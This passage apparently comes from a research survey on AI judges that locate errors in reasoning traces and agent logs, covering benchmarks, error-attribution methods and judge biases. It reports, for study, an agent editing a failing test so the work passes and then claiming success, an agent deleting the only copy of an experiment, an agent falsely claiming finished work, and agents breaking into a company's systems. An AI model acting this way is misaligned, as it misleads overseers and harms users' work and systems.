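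One study measured silent correction by altering correct steps from ProcessBench to make them false, then giving them to eight systems that translate steps into formal statements. A prover tried to prove or refute each statement. One original step assumed that $3^x = 5$ and contained the number 45, which was changed to 51. Kimina, one of the eight systems, declared $x$ to be a real number when translating the correct version but a natural number when translating the false one. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the prover proved the false step.

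All four specialised translation systems often corrected errors in this way. The systems that translated correct steps best were also the most likely to correct wrong ones, so a translator's performance on correct mathematics is a poor guide to its usefulness for error localisation. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected errors much less often. The specialised systems may have learned to produce provable statements because their training examples were mostly true.

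In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in a system that checks students' proofs. If the translation silently repairs a flawed argument, students can't tell whether the system has understood and verified their own reasoning. Repeatedly revising a translation until Lean accepts it could make such repairs more likely.

A translation that silently corrects wrong steps could lead a judge to accept them. As a rough example, suppose that half of 100 doubtful steps are wrong, that the translation corrects 20% of the wrong steps and is otherwise faithful, and that the prover can prove 70% of the true statements it receives. The system then confirms 35 correct steps and 7 wrong ones, so one confirmation in six is false.

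A single missing condition can cause error induction. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. Mathematicians assume the set isn't empty, but a formal statement has to include this condition. Without it, the empty set is a counterexample, and a prover could refute a correct step.

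A common safeguard is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original, as Ospanov and colleagues do in HERMES. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide errors, because the second translation may restore meaning that the first one lost. A more direct check is to test the translator on steps with known errors, as in *FaithformBench*.

### Code that repeats the mistake

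Code can reproduce an error without any mistranslation. Recall the trace that counts the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. Step 6 wrongly claims that the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 24, and step 7 finds four of them. A judge could check step 7 in two ways:

```python
sum(n % 24 == 0 for n in range(1, 101))                 # 4
sum(n % 4 == 0 and n % 6 == 0 for n in range(1, 101))   # 8
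```

Both programs are correct, but the first takes the multiples of 24 from the trace, so it only confirms the trace's count. The second starts from the problem and exposes the error.

VeryTrace reduces this risk by listing the constraints before it reads the trace, but its second stage can reintroduce it. The prompt for that stage instructs the translating model to combine the problem's assumptions with any others in the trace. A false assumption in the trace may then enter the list that the system later uses to audit the steps. A safer design would keep the trace's assumptions separate and check each one against the problem.

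### A failed proof is not a refutation

A step that a prover fails to prove may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove. *MathAdv* (2026) compares successful and failed proof attempts in Lean and finds that many failed attempts begin with a reasonable idea but fail because the prover skips a necessary step, uses an unsuitable command or cites a theorem that doesn't exist.

Some systems treat a technical failure as evidence against the step. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutoring system that translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time. If Lean reports only that parts of the proof are unfinished, the system accepts the step. It treats any other message, even one about an unknown command, as a student error, although the paper acknowledges that the translation could be at fault.

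If a judge treats every failed proof as an error, longer traces are more likely to contain false alarms. With a prover that fails on 10% of correct steps, about 65% of correct ten-step solutions would contain at least one, assuming independent failures. Trying to prove each step's negation as well avoids this. The judge would then mark a step as wrong only if the prover proved the negation, and would keep its earlier judgement if the prover proved neither the step nor its negation.

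### Steps that no tool can test

Some steps contain no claim that could be true or false. Step 2 of the trace about multiples is a choice to count the two sets separately because that seems simpler. A program can check the count that follows, but not whether the method was a good choice. Most of the judges that He and colleagues tested were also worst at recognising strategy errors.

Tools that test steps separately can also miss omitted steps. If a proof divides a problem into three cases and treats only two, every written step may pass its check, and the tool has nothing to run for the third case. Lean would reject the proof if someone formalised it as a whole, because one case would remain open.

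When tools cannot settle a step, the system has to rely on a language model's opinion. It should then record which verdicts come from a tool and which from the judge alone, so that readers know which to treat more sceptically.

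## Finding the first mistake in long agent runs

When an agent runs a command or opens a web page, the log records the result. The log therefore often contains evidence that a judge of written reasoning could get only by using tools. But agents also change files and send messages, so some of their mistakes can't be undone. Their logs can also grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Judging a step by what the agent knew

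A step in an agent run usually has three parts: a thought, an action and an *observation*, which is the environment's response. Suppose a user asks an agent to raise a program's time limit from 30 to 60 seconds:

1. The agent reads the program's README, which names `config.yaml` as the settings file.
2. It sets the limit in `config.yaml` to 60.
3. It runs the tests. One fails with the message "limit is 30, loaded from settings.toml".
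4. It decides that the test is out of date and changes it to expect 30.
5. It runs the tests again, and they all pass.
6. It reports that the task is done.

The first mistake is step 4, where the agent ignored a message containing the right file's name. Step 2, where it edited the wrong file, looks like a mistake only in hindsight, because the agent had no reason to doubt the README.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, turn this distinction into a rule for annotators. A step is an error only if it meets three conditions:

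- It is a decision that changes something, rather than just a look at a file or page.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Observations are never errors. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also forbids annotators from using hindsight and gives them a neutral label for reasonable exploration, such as following a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing. Step 2 above would probably be labelled neutral.

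Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, work at a computer terminal and bioinformatics. Once an agent made a mistake, more mistakes tended to follow. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Yet about 84% of failed runs in these two domains ended on a step that annotators labelled correct, so a judge that starts from the end of a log may find no sign of an error there.

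Some runs don't fit the idea of a single first mistake. In about 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no single step where the run went wrong. In another 343 runs, the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. An agent can also do damage unrelated to the result of its run. One agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. A language model searching the runs for unsafe actions flagged 65, and 54% of them were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. A judge trained only on first-mistake labels could overlook some of the most harmful steps.

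### Who&When and its early results

In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. It has 126 logs from automatically generated teams, with about 9 steps each, and 58 from a hand-designed team, with about 51 steps each. Each log has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure.

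The benchmark came with three simple procedures. *All at once* gives the judge the whole log in a single call. *Step by step* gives the judge a growing part of the log and stops at the first step the judge marks as the error. In *binary search*, the judge picks the half of the log it judges to contain the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

*Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o located the wrong step most accurately with binary search on short logs (16.59%) and with step-by-step judging on long ones (8.77%). When GPT-4o read a long log all at once, it named the right agent in 53.44% of cases but the right step in only 3.51%. Each method has a weakness. Step-by-step judging lacks the later context, binary search discards the earlier context, and a single call has to process the whole log at once.

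### Narrowing the scope first

Sun and colleagues split the task into two stages. The judge first goes through the log step by step and lists each suspicious step, stopping when the list has five entries (three for short logs) or the log ends. It then reads the whole log together with the list and names one step. The list only directs the judge's attention, since nothing is cut from the log.

With GPT-4o, step accuracy rose from 8.77% to 25.93% on the long logs and from 16.59% to 32.54% on the short ones. When the judge instead built the list by looking for two common signs of trouble, an agent exceeding its authority or repeating a command, accuracy rose slightly further, to 27.78% and 33.33%.

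In a control experiment, Sun and colleagues filled the list with random steps. Accuracy on the short logs was still 31.75%, almost as high as with the real list, so most of the gain there must come from something else, perhaps the wording of the final prompt. On the long logs, random lists gave 14.81%, about 11 points lower than the real list. Choosing the steps therefore seems to help, but the difference is only six of the 54 logs tested. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, it was one log. The 8.77% also seems to come from the original set of 58 logs, which makes the headline comparison slightly uneven.

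### Proposing a step and criticising the proposal

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *RAFFLES*, make the judge defend its choice. They define the decisive error as

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : f(\tau_t) > \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau \mid a_t := \tilde a) = 1 \text{ for some } \tilde a \,\}.$$

Here $f(\tau_t)$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. $Z$ is 1 for a successful run, and $\tau \mid a_t := \tilde a$ is the run that would have followed if the agent had done $\tilde a$ instead of $a_t$. The decisive error is the earliest wrong step that the agent could have replaced to make the run succeed.

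The judge reads the log and proposes a step, with separate reasons why the step is wrong, why it decided the outcome and why no earlier step qualifies. Three *evaluators*, also language models, then read the log and check one reason each. Every evaluator returns a criticism and a confidence from 0 to 100. A simple rule also checks that the proposed step matches the log. This feedback all goes into a memory that the judge reads before its next proposal.

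The loop stops when the four confidence scores add up to more than 350, or after a fixed number of rounds. The system then returns the proposal with the highest total, which may be that there is no decisive error.

With Claude Sonnet 4, RAFFLES found the right step in 51.59% of the short Who&When logs and 27.59% of the long ones, compared with 38.10% and 18.20% for the best earlier methods. On two sets of annotated mathematics solutions, its accuracy was 83.78% and 84.91%, compared with 75.46% and 73.58% for a single call. Processing a log of about nine steps cost roughly 12 cents and took 16 seconds.

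RAFFLES never reruns the agent, so its evaluators have to guess whether a different action would have made the run succeed. In the time-limit example, editing `settings.toml` at step 2 would have solved the task. The evaluators' choice between steps 2 and 4 would depend on whether they counted relying on the README as a mistake.

### Tracing back from the symptom

Li, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the failure. Their system, ErrorProbe, receives a log and a description of the symptom, such as a crash or a wrong answer:

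1. A language model tags steps that look suspicious, using an existing list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. One of these is approving work without testing it.
2. The system works out which messages build on which, follows these links back from the symptom, and hides the steps it doesn't reach.
3. A *strategist* reads the shortened log and proposes hypotheses, each with a step and a type of failure.
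4. An *investigator* tests every hypothesis with tools. It can rerun code from the log or check a condition, for example whether a value respects a limit from an earlier step.
5. An *arbiter* discards hypotheses without conclusive evidence, then names the responsible agent and the step.

Language models play all three roles. The process ends after one round, without returning to the log even if the hypotheses were poor.

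The shortened log from stage 2 serves as the judge's memory. It keeps steps according to what depends on them, whereas ECHO keeps them according to distance. ErrorProbe also has a second memory, which keeps patterns from earlier logs for use on later ones. It stores a pattern only if the investigator has reproduced the error and the arbiter's confidence is at least 0.7. In one case, an agent claimed to have written a sorting program, but the file was incomplete. Without the stored patterns, ErrorProbe could not identify the responsible agent. With them, it retrieved advice to check that file operations had succeeded, and identified the right agent and step.

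The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. The judges differ, so it does not show which design is best:

| Method | Judge | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Scope narrowing | GPT-4o | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Scope narrowing with two warning signs | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| ErrorProbe without stored patterns | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.7% | 27.6% |
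| ErrorProbe with stored patterns | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.5% | 29.3% |

The newer methods perform about equally well on the long logs. Each found the right step in about 14 to 17 logs, and with so few logs, a difference of one or two is not meaningful. More elaborate procedures and newer judges clearly helped on the short logs, but there is no sign that they helped on the long ones beyond what scope narrowing had already achieved.

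Li and colleagues ran a separate test without the stored patterns but not without the tracing, the tags or the tools, so it is unclear how much each of those three contributed. The scores are also sensitive to the prompt. As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the whole log in a single call. On the short logs, it scored 41.3% with one prompt and 25.4% with another that follows the original benchmark. That 16-point gap is almost as large as ErrorProbe's 17-point gain over the better prompt.

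ErrorProbe also needs a visible symptom to start from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with silent failures, in which an agent produces valid but wrong output. The time-limit run would be one, because its tests pass and the agent reports success in its final message.

### Searching logs that are too long to read

The methods above give the judge the log, or a growing part of it, as text, which becomes impractical when the log is very long. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a security incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

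In *Continual Search*, a method Raj and colleagues published in September 2026, the judge opens files as it needs them, much as VAGEN opens screenshots. It can read the agent's log, the configuration, the grader's output and any files left behind. It first answers the benchmark's ordinary prompt. In each of three further turns, it gets a new prompt to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined yet. The process always stops after the fourth turn. In the control condition, *Passive Continuation*, the judge starts from the same first answer but is only asked to reconsider it.

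The researchers used four existing benchmarks and a new one, MegaRCA-Mix, with 50 failed runs and a median of 286,000 tokens per run. Higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Median tokens | GPT-5.5: first answer | GPT-5.5: passive | GPT-5.5: search | Opus 4.8: first answer | Opus 4.8: passive | Opus 4.8: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
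| TRAIL (joint accuracy) | 100,000 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When (short logs) | 2,400 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

Searching helped on the three benchmarks with long logs, although GPT-5.5 did just as well on MegaRCA-Mix when it reconsidered without searching. But the large gains on MegaRCA-Mix were in naming the right category of failure, not the right step. The evidence that searching helps locate errors is weaker. On TELBench, where the task is to find the earliest harmful passage, Opus 4.8 got only two more answers right out of 33. On TRAIL, joint accuracy, which requires both the location and the type of an error, rose by 2 points for Opus and 6 for GPT-5.5.

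More computation alone does not explain the improvement. On TRAIL's other measure, which scores the types of error, Continual Search raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.543 and cost $3.43 per log. A majority vote over four separate attempts cost $6.52 and scored only 0.430. Voting can't recover a part of the log that every attempt misses. The judge still did not search very thoroughly. It had read about 20,000 different tokens per TRAIL log after the first turn and 24,000 after the fourth, while the median log has 100,000.

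A better search can also make up for a weaker judge. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 after four turns, about the same as the more expensive Claude Fable 5, which scored 0.498.

Continual Search hurt performance on short logs. The judge had usually read everything by the end of the first turn, so the later prompts only pushed it to change its answer. Ending the search once little unread material remained might prevent this, but Raj and colleagues did not test such a rule. Continual Search also gave no advantage over the first answer in the longest third of the MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench logs.

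Sometimes a run fails because the grader or test environment is faulty, rather than because the agent made a mistake. In MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 identified 5% of these cases in its first answer. After one more turn of searching, it identified 50%, with no false alarms.

### How accuracy changes with length

AgentProcessBench has human labels for every step of 1,000 runs, which average 8.5 steps. The tasks include answering questions with web searches and handling customer requests. Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly and got the first error right in 65.8% of the runs. The 65.8% includes runs that the judge correctly recognised as having no error, so it is a less strict measure than exact localisation.

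On the longest quarter of runs from each source, first-error accuracy was 10.79 to 21.67 points lower, depending on the judge. Accuracy on individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.49 points. This comparison controls for the source of the tasks but not for their difficulty, which the comparisons on written reasoning did not control for either. In three of the four sources, failed runs were longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contained fewer error-free runs. If error-free runs are easier to judge, part of the drop comes from having fewer of them.

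TRAVERSE, the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their collection, has much longer runs. It contains 1,423 of them, with an average of 31 steps and a maximum of 200. Two annotators located the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement on the step, corrected for chance, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows how often six frontier judges found the first mistake in the runs that had one:

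| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 steps | Terminal, exact | Terminal, within 3 steps | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
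| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs, though newer models may do better. The best judges came within three steps about half the time, which would be enough to show a person where to start reading but not to rewrite a run automatically.

Missed errors explain some of the low scores. In software engineering, Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the runs that contained a mistake, so it could not have located the mistakes in the rest. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of them, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. In terminal work, however, Opus was much better at detecting mistakes than locating them. It flagged 92.2% of the flawed runs but named the right step in fewer than a quarter.

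Rahman and colleagues conclude that length itself makes localisation harder. They point to the science runs, where the flawed runs average only 12 steps and scores are much higher. But there are only 38 of these, and they differ from the other runs in more than length. The people who labelled the science runs could also see a language model's suggestions. They were told to check each step independently, but if the suggestions influenced them, the labels would favour judges that reason like that model.

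The paper also states that accuracy falls with length within each domain, but it has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Accuracy doesn't fall with length between the other two domains. Flawed terminal runs average 35 steps and flawed software runs 28, yet most judges did better on the terminal runs. The first mistake comes earlier in the terminal runs, at a median of step 7 rather than step 14. The number of correct steps before the mistake may therefore matter more than the total length, since a judge could wrongly flag any of them.

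### Training a small judge on human labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from an open model with only 4 billion parameters. They used 1,904 software and terminal runs with a label for every step. The labels didn't include reasons, so Gemini 3 Flash was given the correct labels and wrote an analysis of each run. The researchers kept only the analyses whose verdicts all matched the labels, and first trained Scout to imitate them.

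It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote four analyses of each run and received a reward for each. Averaging the accuracy on correct steps, $R_c$, and on wrong steps, $R_i$, would have the same weakness as balanced accuracy, because a judge could earn 0.5 by accepting everything. For flawed runs, Scout's reward instead uses the product:

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout recognises that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. Accepting every step makes both terms zero. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can locate any mistakes. For a sound run, the first term is 0.7 if Scout accepts every step and 0 if it doesn't.

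The reward gives no special weight to the first mistake. The flawed runs in the training data have about six wrong steps each. If Scout missed the first of six and got everything else right, it would earn

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.3 \approx 0.88,$$

although its exact localisation would be wrong. A reward that falls with distance from the first error, like the one for OPV, would match the goal more closely.

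Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the frontier judges on 258 runs held back from training, and also on the science runs, a domain it wasn't trained on. But their text gives no accuracy figure for Scout, so the size of its lead is unclear.

They do give figures for a practical use, choosing the best of several attempts at the same task. Each judge below chose from the same attempts:

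| Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

For comparison, a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.8% of the terminal tasks and 75.6% of the software tasks. Scout led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five terminal tasks and Gemini 3 Flash by about three software tasks. A single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash already solved 76.8% of the software tasks. On the science tasks, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

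These are useful gains for such a small model, but they are weak evidence of how well it locates mistakes. Scout chooses an attempt by estimating only the probability that the whole run is correct. It could estimate this well and still identify the wrong step in the runs it rejects.

### Labels that give the answer away

Developers often create test cases by inserting an error into a run, so that they know exactly where it is. If something in the log reveals the label, a judge can score well on the benchmark without checking anything. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) looked for such clues in three recent benchmarks: Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis.

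In one part of Who&When Pro, the insertion method left no reasoning in the log after the faulty step. A rule that always chose the last step with reasoning was right in 99.7% of 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 was right in 58.8%. A simple classifier that saw only one step at a time also identified the faulty step from its wording in every run. In another part, where the reasoning continued to the end, the same kind of classifier was right in 95.2% of runs.

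Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, without changing the error itself. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task, lost at most 9 points. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels had scored 99.7% to 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points. They had learned in training to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

AFTraj contains both inserted and natural errors, which makes a direct comparison possible:

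| Method | Inserted errors | Natural errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Word classifier that sees one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because about two thirds of the errors are inserted. With a larger share of natural errors, GPT-4.1 would lead. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since all the coding errors are inserted.

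Surface cues can also reveal natural errors. In a larger sample of AFTraj runs by tool-using agents, a classifier given only each step's position, length, format and author role found 63.1% of the natural errors.

The task in Aegis is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. One common measure is a poor test of this, because blaming every agent scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only a completely correct list counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

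ErrorProbe's results are the most vulnerable to this objection of any in this section. Its largest improvement, from 8.7% to 34.6% before it used stored patterns, was on 127 coding runs with inserted errors. It improved less on the natural errors in Who&When, by 17 points on the short logs and 14 on the long ones. The larger gain may still be real, because Xu and Gao did not examine those coding runs and ErrorProbe's models were not trained on the labels.

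The objection applies less directly to scope narrowing, RAFFLES and the frontier judges' scores on TRAVERSE and AgentProcessBench, because the errors in those cases arose naturally and the judges had not trained on the labels. Exploiting giveaways also can't explain low scores like those on TRAVERSE.

Scout's results call for more caution because it was trained on labels from the same collection as its test runs. The mistakes in those runs are natural, and Scout's reported success on science runs suggests that it learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But a classifier that saw only one step at a time might also find many of the first mistakes in TRAVERSE, and Rahman and colleagues did not report such a test. They showed that first mistakes are spread over many positions, so Scout could not have succeeded by always guessing the same position, but it could have relied on clues in the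 wording.

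## How a judge's verdicts go wrong, and how to test for it

A judge can also tell that a trace is wrong without checking any of its steps. Many tests include the correct final answer in the judge's prompt, so the judge can compare it with the trace's answer. Yeadon and colleagues designed their physics study to measure how much of a judge's apparent skill comes from this comparison.

### What the correct answer adds

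The study uses 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Each of the 79 needs several steps of reasoning and has one exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every question once, which gave 237 traces:

- 130 have a correct answer and no error.
- 83 have a wrong answer.
- 24 have a correct answer but contain a false step.

The researchers inserted no errors, so all the mistakes are the models' own. Eight judges, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to the frontier model Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step under four conditions:

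| What the judge received besides the problem and trace | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer-blind) | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The correct answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| The correct answer, described as known to be correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own answer-blind verdict, then the correct answer, described as known to be correct | 78.3% | 41.8% |

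Yeadon and colleagues call the third condition *certification*. It raised balanced accuracy by about 16 points and exact localisation by about 12. A simple comparison puts the first of these gains in perspective. Suppose a program ignores the reasoning and flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the correct one. It flags the 83 traces with wrong answers, misses the 24 others that contain an error, and passes all the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is

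$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + 1\right) \approx 0.888,$$

which is higher than the judges' average under any condition, although the program can never name a faulty step.

The average gain also hides a large difference between the two kinds of flawed trace. The percentages below are averages over the eight judges, and the first two rows are calculated from the study's published figures:

| Traces | Answer-blind | Certified answer |
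|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: flagged | about 65% | about 95% |
| Correct answer, false step: flagged | about 52% | about 44% |
| Sound: passed | 66% | 76% |

Certification helped the judges catch errors only when the final answer was wrong. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, the share they flagged fell by 8.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the decline may be due to chance, but there is no evidence of an improvement. This happened even though the prompt warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

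When judges were given the certified answer, weak ones flagged almost as many of the traces with wrong answers as strong ones did. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Without the certified answer, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was 52.8%, barely better than guessing, while Fable 5's was 84.4%.

The correct answer helped the judges locate some errors, raising their chance-corrected score from 0.20 to 0.31. Part of the rise in exact localisation came from flagging more traces, which gave the judges more chances to hit the right step by luck. Missed errors fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but flags placed too late rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the judges may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped before reaching its source, although the experiment can't confirm this.

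In the fourth condition, judges revised their verdicts after learning the answer. Of the traces they had previously passed, they now flagged 93.8% of those with a wrong answer, but only 18.0% of those with a correct answer and a false step. Learning the answer also made them withdraw flags. Models often change a verdict just because they are asked again, so the researchers subtracted the withdrawal rate in a control run without the answer. The difference was 41 percentage points on sound traces, where withdrawing the flag was right, and 19 points on traces with a false step, where it was wrong.

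### Swapping the answer

Comparing different groups of traces can't rule out that the errors in one group were harder to find, so the researchers kept each trace the same and changed only the answer in the judge's prompt. They tested seven of the eight judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider locks a setting that makes its output vary from run to run.

In the first half of the experiment, the judge was told that the trace's own wrong answer was correct. For the notebook trace, which ends with 11 euros in change, the prompt would give 11 euros as the correct answer instead of 9. The share of flagged traces was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer (95% confidence interval 60.2 to 71.1) and 38.9 points lower than with no answer, so the false answer did more than remove the benefit of a true one.

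Judges sometimes passed traces even when they had already located the error. In 177 cases, a judge had named the exact first error when working answer-blind. The judge passed 2 of these traces when given the true answer and 98 (55.4%) when given the matching false answer.

The second half used 50 sound traces and gave the judge a wrong answer from another model to the same question, again described as known to be correct. The share of flagged traces rose by 58.0 percentage points (interval 45.1 to 69.9). In 199 cases, a judge passed a trace when given the true answer but flagged it when given the wrong one. In 165 of these (82.9%), it blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. These steps were correct by the study's labels, so the judges were inventing errors to explain the disagreement between the two answers.

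Judges that caught more errors without seeing an answer were no less vulnerable to a false one. When shown a false answer that matched the trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.8% of the flawed traces, down from 84.1% with no answer shown, and Fable 5 flagged 19.2%, down from 83.3%. With no answer shown, even the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 36.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least, but only because it flags nearly every trace.

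### When relying on the answer makes sense

Yeadon and colleagues point out that this reliance can be rational, because a trustworthy answer is evidence about the reasoning. In their collection, 55% of all 237 traces are sound, compared with 84% of the 154 that have a correct answer. When the answer is known to be correct, a judge should therefore rate the trace as more likely to be sound. But the judge's score is then harder to interpret, because it combines checking the argument with checking the conclusion.

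The reference answer may also be wrong. The researchers examined 99 of the physics questions closely and judged the reference answer to be incorrect or physically flawed in 16 of them. If a solver gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark, the judge faces the same situation as in the first swapped-answer test, but by accident.

A developer who needs accurate labels still has good reason to give the judge a verified answer. Theron did so, and the prompt also states that a valid method different from the reference is not an error, which should prevent some false alarms. But we can't infer from the resulting accuracy how well the same model would do without the answer.

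The physics study's result for correct answers with false steps comes from only 24 traces, and one person settled most of their labels. The labellers could see the correct answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in traces that agreed with them. Most of the 24 errors were harmless, so a system that looks for decisive errors could reasonably ignore them, although the judges in this study were told to report them.

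The swapped-answer experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares verdicts on the same trace. Its second half assumes that the labellers missed no errors in the 50 sound traces. Fable 5 returned usable pairs of verdicts for only 38 of these, and the lead author had accidentally consulted it on about three disputed labels. Leaving Fable 5 out hardly changes the main effects, which become 63.8 and 56.7 points. All the questions were in physics, and none of the errors was meant to deceive a judge. The direction of the effect seems well established for these judges, but its size could differ for other subjects and models.

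### Flagging too much or too little

Judges also differ greatly in how readily they flag a trace when they have no answer to rely on. These are the answer-blind results for the eight judges in the physics study, where 45% of traces contain an error:

| Judge | All traces flagged | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 97.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 38.0% |
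| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 72.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 34.3% | 73.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 42.6% | 83.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 38.9% | 89.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest recall, but it flags correct work almost as often as incorrect work, so a flag from it raises the probability of an error only from 45% to 46%. A flag from Fable 5 raises it to 94%. Kimi K3 misses most errors, though it ran with little reasoning to save money and might do better with more. Claude Opus 4.6 also tended to miss errors on the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify.

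A developer can sometimes correct such a tendency by changing how confident the judge must be before a flag counts. This works only if the judge's confidence is informative. A common measure of this is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen flawed trace a higher error confidence than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.47 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Guessing would give 0.5, so raising the threshold would be unlikely to make DeepSeek V4 Flash useful here.

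Recall can be misleading even when it is far from 100%. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script that always follows the rules produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty versions of such runs by changing one step in each. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

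One judge could read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types, although nothing in its input could have revealed them. It had flagged the original correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the second rate from the first. If $\hat{y}$ is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, $\tau_i$ is a faulty run and $\tau_i^0$ is the correct run it came from, the *paired discrimination* over $N$ pairs is

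$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^0)\big).$$

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags faulty and correct versions equally often. The results for three judges over all six types of fault were:

| Judge | Faults flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination | Faults located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reads only the reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 | not applicable |
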